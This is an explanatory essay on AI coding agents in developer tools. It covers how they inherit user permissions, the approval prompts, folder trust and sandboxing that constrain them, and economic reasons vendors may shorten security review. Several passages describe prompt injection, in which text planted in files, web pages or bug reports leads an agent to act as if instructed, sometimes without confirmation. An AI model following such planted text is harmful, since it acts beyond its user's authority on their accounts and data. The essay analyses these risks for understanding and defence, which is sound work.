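# Why software vendors add AI agents to established developer tools, and how incentives shape their security review

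## What changes when a developer tool gains an AI agent?

Software developers do most of their work in three kinds of program. They write, run and debug code in an integrated development environment (IDE), the most widely used being Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). They type commands into a terminal to use tools with a command-line interface (CLI). They manage rented servers, storage and accounts from a cloud console, a web page or tool from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft's Azure. Since early 2025, vendors have added AI agents to all three. Earlier assistants only suggested text, whereas these agents are AI models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands.

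Most of these agents act with the permissions of the person who starts them, so an agent that makes a mistake or is manipulated by an outsider can affect anything that person can access. Vendors may have released agents in this form because of competition, user demand, harm that falls on others, risks they missed, or risks that nobody can yet remove. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what an agent does inside a tool and what can stop it.

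### From suggesting code to running it

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released Copilot in 2021 as a code-completion tool. It predicted the next few lines as a developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored them. GitHub then added a chat panel, where developers asked questions and copied the answers into their code, and later a mode that proposed edits across several files. GitHub (2025) presents agents as the next stage. At every earlier stage, the model's output had no effect until a person used it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly says that chat assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself", while an agent reads files, runs commands and makes changes as the user watches or steps away.

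Copilot's agent mode appeared as a preview in early 2025. *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent picks the relevant files, proposes edits and terminal commands, checks the results and repeats until the task is done. According to Microsoft's *Agent mode for every developer* (2025), all VS Code users had agent mode at the beginning of April, and users of Visual Studio, Eclipse, Xcode and the JetBrains editors had it six weeks later. AWS moved about as quickly with its assistant, Amazon Q Developer. According to AWS's *Document history for Amazon Q Developer User Guide*, agentic chat was added to editors on 1 May 2025 and extended to every supported IDE on 5 June.

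### One request, step by step

A developer might ask an AI agent to "fix this failing test", where a test is a short program that checks whether other code gives the right result. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its command-line agent, breaks such a request into six steps: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

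The model can only produce text. A surrounding program, which Anthropic calls the harness, offers it a set of tools and runs the ones it selects. Nikolic explains that in Copilot, the first message to the model contains the user's request, a summary of the project's structure, details such as the operating system, and a description of each tool. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next message, and the cycle repeats. Examples from GitHub include tools that read a file, edit a file or run a terminal command.

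To fix the failing test, the agent first runs the project's test command, which executes the project's code, and whatever that code calls, under the developer's account. The agent then uses the developer's read access to read the error output and open source files. Claude Code can read the whole project folder, and files elsewhere with the user's permission. What an agent reads goes to the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, so code leaves the machine even when the agent edits only local files. The agent edits the code using the developer's write access. If the test fails because a software package is missing, the agent may install one, which brings in outside code over the developer's network connection. Finally, it runs the tests again, which now executes code the agent has just written.

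A developer's machine normally stores the keys and tokens that open code repositories, servers and cloud accounts, and the developer's ordinary tools use them automatically. An agent that starts the same tools gets the same access, so it doesn't need an identity of its own. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) quotes John Cranney, an engineering executive at the training company Secure Code Warrior, as similarly saying that agents "work within the privilege level of the developer executing them".

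Inheriting the developer's environment is convenient because the agent can run the project's real tests there with no further configuration. How much the agent inherits is partly a design choice. When Claude Code runs on the web, for example, Anthropic isolates each session in a virtual machine, replaces the user's GitHub token with a limited-scope credential, and lets the session push changes only to the current branch.

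### When the material contains instructions

A model receives the user's request, the contents of files and the output of tools as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are the user's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. In the example above, the text could be in a source file comment or on a web page that the agent consults about the error. The attacker needs no access to the developer's machine. Cranney told Lazzaro in December 2025 that no model provider had solved the problem, and that every new input to a coding agent therefore adds a possible route for attack.

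Developers have long known that running unfamiliar code is dangerous, but they could open and read it in relative safety. That assumption fails when a tool gains an AI agent. Microsoft now warns in Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* that an agent could pull any file in a project into its context, and that any of those files could in theory carry an injection.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) expands both what an agent can read and what it can do. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connections that developers had to build for each source. A small program called an MCP server lists tools, each of which performs one operation with defined inputs, and the model selects which one to use. For example, a server for a bug tracker could let the agent fixing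 the test read the original bug report, which may contain text written by a stranger.

According to the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, tools "may require user consent prior to execution", which leaves much of the decision to each product. Vendors also do not necessarily vouch for the servers. Anthropic, for example, checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit their security. AWS added MCP to its command-line agent on 29 April 2025 and to its editor agent on 12 June. In its documentation history, the first record of a way for an organisation to switch MCP off is dated 21 August.

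### What can stop an action

The most visible check is the approval prompt, the dialog in which a tool asks the user to allow an action. When Copilot's agent mode was released in preview, every terminal command needed approval, and Nikolic listed automatic approval of specific commands among the planned improvements. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* now describes three levels for Copilot sessions. Manual, the default, runs common read-only commands automatically and requires confirmation for risky ones, such as deletions. Under Assisted, a second model judges each action, and the user is prompted only for those it does not approve. Allow all removes the prompts. Claude Code has moved further away from prompting for each action. In current versions, interactive sessions start in a mode called Auto, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks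 risky ones instead of prompting the user.

Approval prompts work only if people read them, and people who approve dozens of commands in an hour stop reading. Microsoft calls this approval fatigue in Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. The automatic rules also have weaknesses because they rely on recognising a command's text, and Microsoft describes them as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

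Folder trust applies before the agent starts. VS Code opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which disables agents along with the terminal and other features that could run the project's code. The developer lifts the restriction by declaring the folder trusted. This only partly addresses the risks an agent adds. Anyone who wants the agent's help has to grant trust first, usually before reading every file, and trusting the folder does not protect against a hostile web page that the agent fetches later.

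A sandbox uses the operating system to confine a running command to certain folders and, if configured, certain network addresses, so it still applies when the user has approved something harmful. Microsoft still labels VS Code's sandbox a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. It covers terminal commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and turning it on does not by itself block outgoing network traffic. These gaps matter more when the agent acts without asking for approval. Copilot sessions in a Git worktree, a separate working copy of a project, always run at the Allow all permission level, even though a worktree does not restrict commands or network access, according to VS Code's documentation.

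Undo helps only after an agent has acted, and it can reverse only some changes. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but it cannot reverse a change to a remote database or a deployment.

A threat model is the vendor's statement of which attacks a product should withstand and which are the user's responsibility. It determines which failures of these checks count as the vendor's fault. Anthropic, for example, tells users that they are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. A GitHub spokesperson told Lazzaro that the company follows "a strict threat model" for agents, with rules that include showing users all the context and preventing irreversible changes.

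The threat model also affects which flaws are publicly recorded. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and a vendor that regards some behaviour as the user's responsibility has little reason to request one. Even flaws that a vendor fixes may lack an entry. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin on several prompt-injection flaws, identifies them by AWS's own bulletin number and lists no CVE. CVE counts are therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two vendors' agents.

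### What an agent can reach in each setting

In an IDE, an agent can reach the open project, the terminal, the editor's error reports and any connected MCP servers. It can also reach project files that the editor acts on automatically, such as settings that specify which program the editor should run to check the code. An agent that can edit those files can change what the editor does next, even if it never runs a command directly.

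A CLI agent runs outside an editor and can reach whatever the terminal can. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* covers editor and CLI agents together because both run on the developer's own machine without isolation, and credentials exposed there give access to other systems. CLI agents can also run unattended in scripts, where Claude Code generally skips its folder-trust check.

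In a cloud console, the agent starts from the customer's account. AWS's *Introducing agentic capabilities for Amazon Q Developer Chat* (2025) announced in June that the console assistant could choose among the functions of more than 200 services. When asked why a payment function was returning errors, it would collect the logs, examine the function's configuration and permissions, and check connected services and recent changes. Five weeks later, AWS (2025) extended the assistant to customers' stored data, including files and database records. AWS has since merged the console chat into what it calls the AWS assistant. Microsoft followed in November 2025 with Azure Copilot agents for work such as migration and deployment.

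Permissions are more explicit on cloud platforms than on a laptop, but the agent still usually inherits the user's access. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer permissions reference* describes a single permission that lets Amazon Q call any AWS function the signed-in user may call. Administrators can narrow it to particular actions or regions. Azure's assistant also has only the user's access and must ask before making changes, according to Microsoft's *Managing access to Copilot in Azure*. These limits are only as good as the permissions a company has set for its employees. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, warns that a user with overly broad access can now easily make changes that disrupt operations. Employees who lacked the skill to use some of their access can now use it by typing a request in plain English.

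Microsoft also offers an agent with its own identity, the Azure SRE Agent, which is built to keep services running. If that identity lacks permission for a task, an authorised administrator can let the agent use their credentials for that one operation, after which it returns to its own identity.

The three settings overlap. If a developer has logged in to a cloud account from the terminal, a local agent can get into that account too, without the controls that the console places on its own assistant.

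### Added agents and agent-first products

Some vendors added an agent to a product that already had users, features and security assumptions. Examples are Copilot in VS Code, Amazon Q in editors and the AWS console, and the AI Assistant and Junie agents in JetBrains IDEs. Other products were built around an agent from the start, including Claude Code and the editors Cursor, AWS's Kiro and Google's Antigravity. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* dates Antigravity to November 2025. All three editors reuse VS Code's code. Enterprise DNA notes that Kiro builds on Code OSS, the open-source base of VS Code.

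The boundary between a developer tool and its AI agent moves. AWS renamed the Amazon Q command-line tool Kiro CLI in November 2025. It closed Amazon Q in editors to new sign-ups in May 2026 and will end support for it there in April 2027, while the console version continues. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* gives the reason that AI which understands a whole project "requires a purpose-built environment".

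If agent-first products have the same flaws as agents added to older tools, then adding an agent to old software cannot be the whole cause. Cursor, Kiro and Antigravity are imperfect controls because they inherited VS Code's code and many of its older features, so a flaw they share with Copilot may still come from VS Code. Claude Code is a better control because it doesn't need an editor.

The AWS bulletin of October 2025 shows an overlap between the two kinds of product. In both Amazon Q and Kiro, injected text could lead the agent to act without the user's confirmation. AWS responded by requiring confirmation in both, though in Kiro only when the user has chosen Supervised mode. The IDEsaster flaws, which a researcher published two months later, also affected both kinds. Even when products share code, vendors can configure it differently. Cursor supports the folder-trust check it took over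 from VS Code but ships with it turned off.

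## What could explain releasing agents with broad access?

Before a vendor adds an AI agent to a developer tool, it must decide how long to test the agent, what the agent can access by default and when the agent must ask the user for permission. Economists and computer scientists have studied similar decisions about ordinary software since about 2000. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical shortcomings do.

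Five explanations could account for vendors releasing agents with broad access. Three concern the vendor's incentives: competition, demand and cost-shifting. The other two are that the vendor missed the risk, and that the risk would have been difficult for anyone to prevent.

### Competition

The competition explanation is that vendors release agents early and grant them broad access because waiting would lose customers to rivals. Anderson traced this pressure to the economics of software. A program is often worth more to each user when many others use it, the first copy costs far more to produce than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up dominated by one firm, so a vendor gains a lot by arriving early. Anderson called the resulting attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it rational in many of these markets.

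Developer tools fit this account only partly. A developer who moves between editors built on VS Code, such as Cursor and Kiro, has little to relearn. So a vendor can lose customers quickly, but it can also win them back, which makes being first less valuable than it was for an operating system.

Early release also costs less when a vendor can repair its product after selling it. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write whether a thousand or a million customers install it, so the firm has reason to release early with more bugs and fix them once it has more customers. An earlier version (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) also modelled competition between two firms. The firm with the more valuable product entered the market sooner than a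 monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and spent more on patching.

Early release can benefit customers in this model because they get to use the product sooner. A monopolist in the model releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The argument is weaker for agents that can change live systems, because patching the program doesn't restore a deleted database or undo a password leak.

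The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure among AI developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. If this pressure is the main reason for broad access, one would expect firms that are losing market share to release agents with the fewest controls, and vendors to relax their controls soon after a rival does. One would also expect vendors to tighten controls once their market position is secure. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) describes this sequence for software platforms, whose vendors commonly ignored security while building their market position and later added too much of it to lock customers in.

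Competition can also increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled an AI company that supplies one model to several competing firms. Accidents raise a firm's costs, and firms with lower costs take sales from their rivals, so the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. But the analysis assumes that the competing firms bear the cost of their own accidents and that none of them gains by releasing first, and it excludes catastrophic risks. The results suggest that rivalry alone need not weaken safety, and that competition can explain releasing agents with broad access only if firms also gain by releasing early or others bear the damage.

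### Demand

User demand could explain why vendors grant broad access, because users want capable agents and dislike interruptions. Even a vendor with no rivals would still have this incentive, since a more useful agent attracts more paying users.

Anderson gave the older example of Windows NT. It had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed equivalent system services, so the controls often made no difference. Stricter rules would have made applications harder to write, and Microsoft's success depended on appealing to the people who wrote them. Letting an agent inherit all of a developer's permissions is similar. Security measures in developer tools slow down the vendor's own customers.

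If demand is the main cause, we would expect vendors to remove warnings after users complain about them, and to offer stricter defaults to cautious buyers, such as a bank that wants its administrators to approve every outside connection. Demand would not easily explain why a vendor gave the same broad access to everyone, including customers who had asked for less.

A vendor can also cut warnings after complaints because it fears that annoyed users will leave, which is the competition explanation. Products whose users can't easily leave help to distinguish competition from demand. For example, a company that runs its servers on AWS can't switch to Azure's console assistant to manage them. If AWS still removes warnings that such customers dislike, demand is the more likely reason.

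Users' preferences are also an incomplete guide to how much access an agent should have. Anderson recounts economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers being used in attacks on Amazon or Microsoft. Developers could likewise be right that an agent with broad access serves their own interests, even if it puts other people at risk.

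### Cost-shifting

Under the cost-shifting explanation, vendors review too little because customers and third parties bear most of the damage. Anderson's main example was fraud at cash machines. American banks had to prove a customer wrong when a withdrawal was disputed, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks did. The problems a vendor chooses to fix are therefore a better test of this explanation than the size of its security budget.

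Customers may punish a careless vendor by going elsewhere. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell worked out when this happens, using the example of food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know the risk at each restaurant, they avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants take proper care even when the law doesn't hold them liable. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for having a cleaner kitchen, so standards stay low. A vendor can therefore shift the cost of its carelessness to others only when customers can't compare sellers or when the victims aren't customers.

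Customers have little basis for comparing the safety of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, gathered public information on 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. The index omits tools it classes as coding-only, such as GitHub Copilot, so it covers only part of the market for developer tools.

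Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly a market can work when buyers can't see quality. In one example, no used cars are sold even though buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at every other price.

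Anderson and Moore saw a milder version of this problem in software, where the market doesn't collapse. Buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's security claims, so they won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. Contracts may not help. In his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell pointed out that customers who underestimate a risk tend to reject a strong warranty, because it raises the price and seems to offer them little. For the same reason, developers who think an agent is safe may accept terms that make them responsible for its actions.

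Better-informed customers would not fully protect third parties, such as people whose records are in a database that a developer's agent can reach. Liability could make vendors consider those people, but Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) explains that it may fail because victims may not sue or the firm may be unable to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. A start-up with a popular editor is closer to that position than Microsoft or Amazon. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents and finds that firms check agents too little whenever the firms bear only part of the harm.

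If vendors are shifting costs to users, we would expect them to fix the flaws that hurt their own business and use terms of service and threat models to leave users responsible for the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this can happen with agents when the person who approves the last step is exposed to blame and the designer of the component that caused the error is not. An approval prompt can shift blame to the user in this way when the user can't realistically judge the command.

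Assigning a risk to users isn't always cost-shifting, though. Anderson and Moore note that legal theorists want liability to fall on whoever can best manage the risk, which is sometimes the user. For example, developers know better than Microsoft whether they trust the author of a project they have just downloaded. Assigning the risk to users is suspicious when the vendor could have prevented the damage more easily than they could.

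### Missed risk

The vendor may not have foreseen how an agent would change the risk of features already in its product. The risk from an editor's settings file, for example, was modest when only the developer edited it but grew once an agent could too. Engineers who reviewed the settings feature years earlier had no reason to consider an agent, and those who built the agent may not have known about every setting.

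In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad, but Anderson and Moore observed that in many cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is. Such a vendor may review its software too little without trying to shift losses onto others.

If vendors missed the risks, we would expect most flaws to appear where an agent interacts with an older feature. We would also expect vendors to fix reported flaws promptly and search for related ones, because they would then know what to look for. Repeated reports of the same kind of flaw would count against this explanation, as would evidence that a vendor's own staff had described the problem before release.

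A vendor that fixes a flaw quickly after it becomes public doesn't thereby prove that it hadn't known about the flaw. Anderson and Moore cite research in which public disclosure made vendors fix flaws faster. Publicity both informs the vendor and threatens its reputation, so a vendor that had knowingly been shifting costs might act as quickly as one that had just learned of the flaw. A fix that follows a private report, with no publication date approaching, is better evidence that the vendor hadn't known.

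A vendor's incentives also affect what it knows. Looking for flaws takes time and money, and a vendor that expects to bear little of the damage has less reason to look. It could then truthfully say it was unaware of a risk that a longer review would have found.

### Difficulty

The last explanation is that the main risks cannot yet be removed, whatever a vendor's incentives. Anderson argued that attackers have an advantage in any large program because they need only one flaw, while defenders need to find them all. In a hypothetical program with a million bugs, if an attacker finds one in a year and a far better-funded defender finds 100,000, there is only a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug.

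Agents expose developer tools to prompt injection, which vendors cannot fix like an ordinary bug. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports testing Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 attacks on five real codebases. The weakness appeared across products, programming languages and underlying models, and the paper attributes it to how assistants handle outside material. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that attackers who adapted their methods to a defence got past more than 90% of published defences. According to the review, the threat is likely to persist because the abilities that make agents useful also make them exploitable.

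If difficulty is the main cause, every vendor should have the same kinds of flaw, including those with secure market positions and strong reasons to be careful. Fixes should reduce the problem without ending it. If one vendor had eliminated a risk easily, that would show the others could have done so too.

Technical difficulty can explain why an agent has a flaw, but not why a vendor released it with access to everything its user can reach. The vendor could have waited, or confined the agent to fewer files and accounts. Anderson considered a similar remedy for ordinary software: making the security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly. He thought this was unlikely soon because it would make applications harder to develop, and so make a platform less appealing to developers. Vendors may be able to avoid some risks that look technically unavoidable, but only by selling a less attractive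 product.

### A model of review time

A simple model shows how the explanations would affect the length of a vendor's review. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A vendor reviews an agent for t weeks before release, and each week of delay costs it D in profit. An incident would cause total damage L, of which the vendor bears a share s. Without review the probability of an incident is p. Review lowers this at a rate k, so after t weeks it is p·e^(−kt). The vendor chooses t to minimise:

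D·t + s·L·p·e^(−kt)

D·t is the cost of waiting, and the rest is the damage the vendor expects to pay for. Shavell's general model of accidents has the same form, in which a person chooses how much care to take by adding the cost of care to the expected harm. Another week of review is worthwhile if it prevents more damage to the vendor than it costs in delay. Early weeks prevent the most, and the benefit then shrinks until it equals D. The best review time is therefore:

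t = (1/k)·ln(sLpk/D)

If sLpk is no more than D, even the start of a review isn't worth its cost, and the best t is zero.

Suppose D is $2 million, L is $500 million, p is 0.2, k is 0.1 and s is 1. The first week of review then prevents nearly $10 million of expected damage, while the delay costs $2 million. The vendor should review for 16.1 weeks, when the probability of an incident has fallen from 20% to 4%. The table shows the results of changing one number at a time.

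| Change | Explanation | Best review time | Actual probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16.1 weeks | 4% |
| Delay costs $5 million a week | Competition or demand | 6.9 weeks | 10% |
| Vendor bears a quarter of the damage | Cost-shifting | 2.2 weeks | 16% |
| Vendor believes p is 0.05, when it is 0.2 | Missed risk | 2.2 weeks | 16% |
| Review lowers risk at a rate of 0.02 | Difficulty | 0 weeks | 20% |

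A vendor that bears a quarter of the damage from an incident makes the same choice as one that bears all of it but thinks an incident is a quarter as likely as it really is, because each expects to lose a quarter as much. An outsider who knew only that the review lasted two weeks couldn't tell whether the vendor had ignored harm to others or misjudged the risk. A short review can even be a good sign. If k rises to 0.5, perhaps because of better testing tools, the best review takes 6.4 weeks and leaves a 0.8% probability of an incident.

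The same calculation can favor skipping review altogether when the risk is hardest to reduce. With k at 0.02, a 16-week review would prevent about $27 million of expected damage and cost $32 million in delay. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) reaches a related conclusion about firms protecting their own data. Under plausible assumptions, a firm should spend little or nothing on extremely vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much. The model excludes catastrophic losses, which a firm would have reason to avoid even if doing so cost more than the expected damage.

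Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad classes of risk, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later article on their model, gives the exact limit as the expected loss divided by e. The review-time model has the same limit. In the original example, the vendor gives up $32 million by delaying release to reduce an expected loss of $100 million. Even a vendor that bore all the damage and knew all the risks would still release an agent that might cause harm.

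The explanations also reinforce one another. The best review lasts 6.9 weeks when delay costs $5 million a week, and 2.2 weeks when the vendor bears a quarter of the damage. When both are true, the best choice is no review. Looking for a single cause may therefore be a mistake, since moderate pressures can have a large effect together.

D combines the effects of demand and competition, because it includes both sales postponed until the agent is ready and sales lost for good to rivals. A postponed sale leaves a customer without a useful tool for a while, whereas most of the loss from a sale that goes to a rival falls on the vendor, because the customer still gets a tool. If D consists mainly of sales lost to rivals, vendors will review less than customers would want, even when the vendors bear all the damage. A rule that made every vendor wait equally long would reduce the sales lost to rivals,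 but customers would still miss the benefits of the tool while they waited.

The model covers only the choice of when to release. A vendor can also restrict what the agent can reach, which lowers L but makes the agent less useful. It can also keep testing and patching after release, as in Arora and colleagues' model. A vendor that releases early with narrow access may be more careful than one that reviews for months and then gives the agent access to everything.

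### What incidents can show

A documented incident can show that a flaw existed, which feature it involved, which products shared it, how the vendor responded and how long a fix took. These facts are direct evidence for or against several of the predictions, such as whether flaws appear in old features. They rarely show what the vendor knew before release or why it chose a default. The vendor's own statements and internal documents are better evidence for those questions.

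Many incident reports come from firms that sell defences. John Cranney, whom Lazzaro quoted on the risks of coding agents, works for a company that sells security training. Such firms are often right, and a vendor's fix usually confirms that the flaw was real. But the firms choose which products to examine and how alarming to make the results sound. Anderson and Moore raised a sharper concern about companies that bought information on flaws to protect their subscribers first. These companies could make their service more valuable by leaking the information, which would harm non-subscribers.

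Tests by academic researchers have a different limitation. A high attack success rate in a laboratory shows that a defence is weak, but not how often anyone attacks ordinary users.

Other incidents never become public. A company whose agent deletes its own data may have no duty to tell anyone, and publicity could embarrass it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines insurance for AI agents, says that firms facing possible lawsuits suppress the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same with AI. The unpublished cases probably differ from the published ones, because researchers who find a flaw usually want credit for it, while companies that suffer an expensive loss often prefer silence. The public record may therefore overrepresent demonstrations relative to real losses.

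There is also no count of safe uses to compare with the incidents. Ten serious failures would be alarming in ten thousand agent sessions but remarkably few in ten billion. Without that count, nobody can calculate an agent's risk or tell whether one vendor's product is safer than another's. A popular product will have more reported flaws partly because more people use it and more researchers study it. A vendor that publishes its mistakes will look worse than one that hides them.

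Comparing vendors that share a flaw, and often learn of it at about the same time, avoids some of these problems. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used this method for ordinary software and found that how quickly a vendor issued a patch depended on competition from rivals with the same flaw, and also on vendors in other markets that shared it. A quick fix may therefore reflect what other companies are doing as well as the vendor's own concern for security. The method also measures only what happens after a flaw is known, so it reveals little about how carefully each vendor reviewed its product before release.

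## How much does competition explain?

Competition explains much of why vendors added agents to developer tools so quickly. Spending on AI coding tools multiplied within a year, developers switched tools within months, and a senior Microsoft executive feared that rivals would displace GitHub as well as Copilot. It is much harder to establish whether competition also led vendors to shorten security reviews or give agents wider access.

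### A large market that changes hands quickly

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that companies now spend $34.0 billion a year on AI coding tools, more than on any other kind of AI application. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this is 7.7 times the previous year's figure. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together account for $24.0 billion of the total, up from about $1 billion. Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, so it is an interested party. Its estimates are also less exact than they look, because they combine a survey of nearly 400 American executives with its own analysis of the market.

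Spending on all other coding tools grew too, by 2.9 times to about $10 billion, but their market share fell from more than three-quarters to less than a third. A vendor could have had record sales and still lost market share. The figures are worst for established companies that added agents to older products. Menlo attributes 96% of coding spending to companies built around AI, which leaves about $1.4 billion for all others.

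To find out how many developers use each tool, JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026.

| Tool | Vendor | Developers using it at work, May–July 2026 | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 39% | 18% in January 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 21% | 29% a year earlier |
| Codex | OpenAI | 16% | 3% in January 2026 |
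| Cursor | Anysphere | 12% | 18% in January 2026 |

JetBrains sells tools that compete with all four. It weighted the answers to account for respondents' familiarity with its products, among other things. Its own AI tools came out at only 9%, so there is little sign that the results were biased in its favor.

Developers apparently found it easy to switch tools, unlike the customers in Anderson's account of software markets. Cursor lost a third of its share in about six months, while Claude Code more than doubled its own. Some of Claude Code's gain came from people who also kept their old tool, but 31% of all developers, about four in five Claude Code users, named it their most-used tool.

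Large companies move more slowly. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found in early 2026 that Copilot was still the leading coding tool among large enterprises, and that 65% of them preferred established vendors' products when available. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, so it had no obvious reason to favor Microsoft. Its finding and Menlo's can both be true if many companies pay for inexpensive Copilot subscriptions but spend far more on Claude Code.

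Sums of this size could press even a careful vendor to release an agent sooner. At $34 billion a year, the market is worth about $650 million a week. Suppose a vendor has a tenth of it and loses a tenth of its weekly sales for each week it holds an agent back. Delay then costs about $6.5 million a week. In the earlier model of review time, raising the weekly cost of delay from $2 million to $6.5 million cuts the best review from 16 weeks to about four. This rough calculation treats sales as profit, and a larger market also means more damage when an agent fails, which would justify a longer review.

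### What a vendor earns from an agent

A code-completion tool works only while a developer is at the keyboard, but an agent can keep calling a model after the developer has gone home. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, agents now account for 80% of the text processed. Their traffic has grown 37-fold since it overtook human-driven use in February 2026, while human-driven use has grown fivefold. Menlo Ventures concludes that spending now depends on how much work agents do rather than on how many people use them. A vendor that charges by usage earns nothing while an agent waits overnight for someone to approve a command.

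Under a flat subscription, the same agent costs the vendor money. Microsoft spent more on running the models for its heaviest Copilot users than they paid each month, The Information, a technology news site, reported in May 2026. Parekh's *AI: Microsoft slipping in AI Coding with Github Copilot* quotes the article at length. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in April that increased Copilot use had reduced profit margins in the cloud business. GitHub announced that month that it would charge by usage, and it temporarily stopped accepting new customers for its cheaper subscriptions.

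By then, Microsoft had been offering Copilot's agent mode, with the developer's own permissions, for about a year. Usage revenue therefore explains little of the original decision, unless Microsoft was already planning the new prices. But that revenue now gives Microsoft a reason to keep agents running with few interruptions.

Dotan (2025), in *Microsoft Fumbled Its Lead in AI Coding*, reported that GitHub staff were frustrated by executives' mixed messages about whether to make money or reach more developers. Copilot had 15 million users in April 2025 but 4.7 million paying users that December, so most users evidently paid nothing. Such losses make sense if developers who adopt a tool will later pay for it or for something else the vendor sells.

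Developers also supply data. According to The Information's article, Microsoft is training its own coding models on code that its roughly 100,000 software engineers write and edit, and has started using data from Copilot's external customers. An agent is a particularly good source of data. A completion tool can record whether the developer accepted a suggestion, but an agent that runs the tests can also record whether the code worked.

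SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, paid $60 billion for Cursor, the clearest evidence of how valuable a regular place in developers' work is. If Menlo's estimate is right, that is about six times what companies spend in a year on all coding tools not made by AI laboratories. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) notes that SpaceX had praised Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", which would give SpaceX access to new customers. SpaceX was presumably paying for what it could sell those engineers later.

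Vendors gain more as developers hand more of their work to the agent. Wider access encourages this, because an agent that can't run the tests can't finish the job. But vendors can also win more work by making the agent dependable, and a vendor whose agent wipes a customer's disk loses that customer. The revenue model therefore gives vendors a clearer reason to broaden access than to shorten security review.

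### Microsoft and GitHub

GitHub is the best-documented case of an established vendor under competitive pressure. Microsoft bought it in 2018 for $7.5 billion and largely let it operate independently. GitHub's Copilot had almost no competition until 2024, when Cursor began to handle more complex tasks while Copilot still mainly completed lines of code. Claude Code followed in 2025.

In January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, created a division called CoreAI under Jay Parikh to bring the company's AI and software engineering teams together. ITPro's *Microsoft is shaking up GitHub in preparation for a battle* describes what followed. In May, GitHub launched a separate coding agent for tasks of low to medium complexity. In August, GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced that he would leave, and the remaining leaders began reporting to Parikh's division. In early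 2026, Microsoft reorganized teams again to improve GitHub's agents and fend off competition from Anthropic and Cursor.

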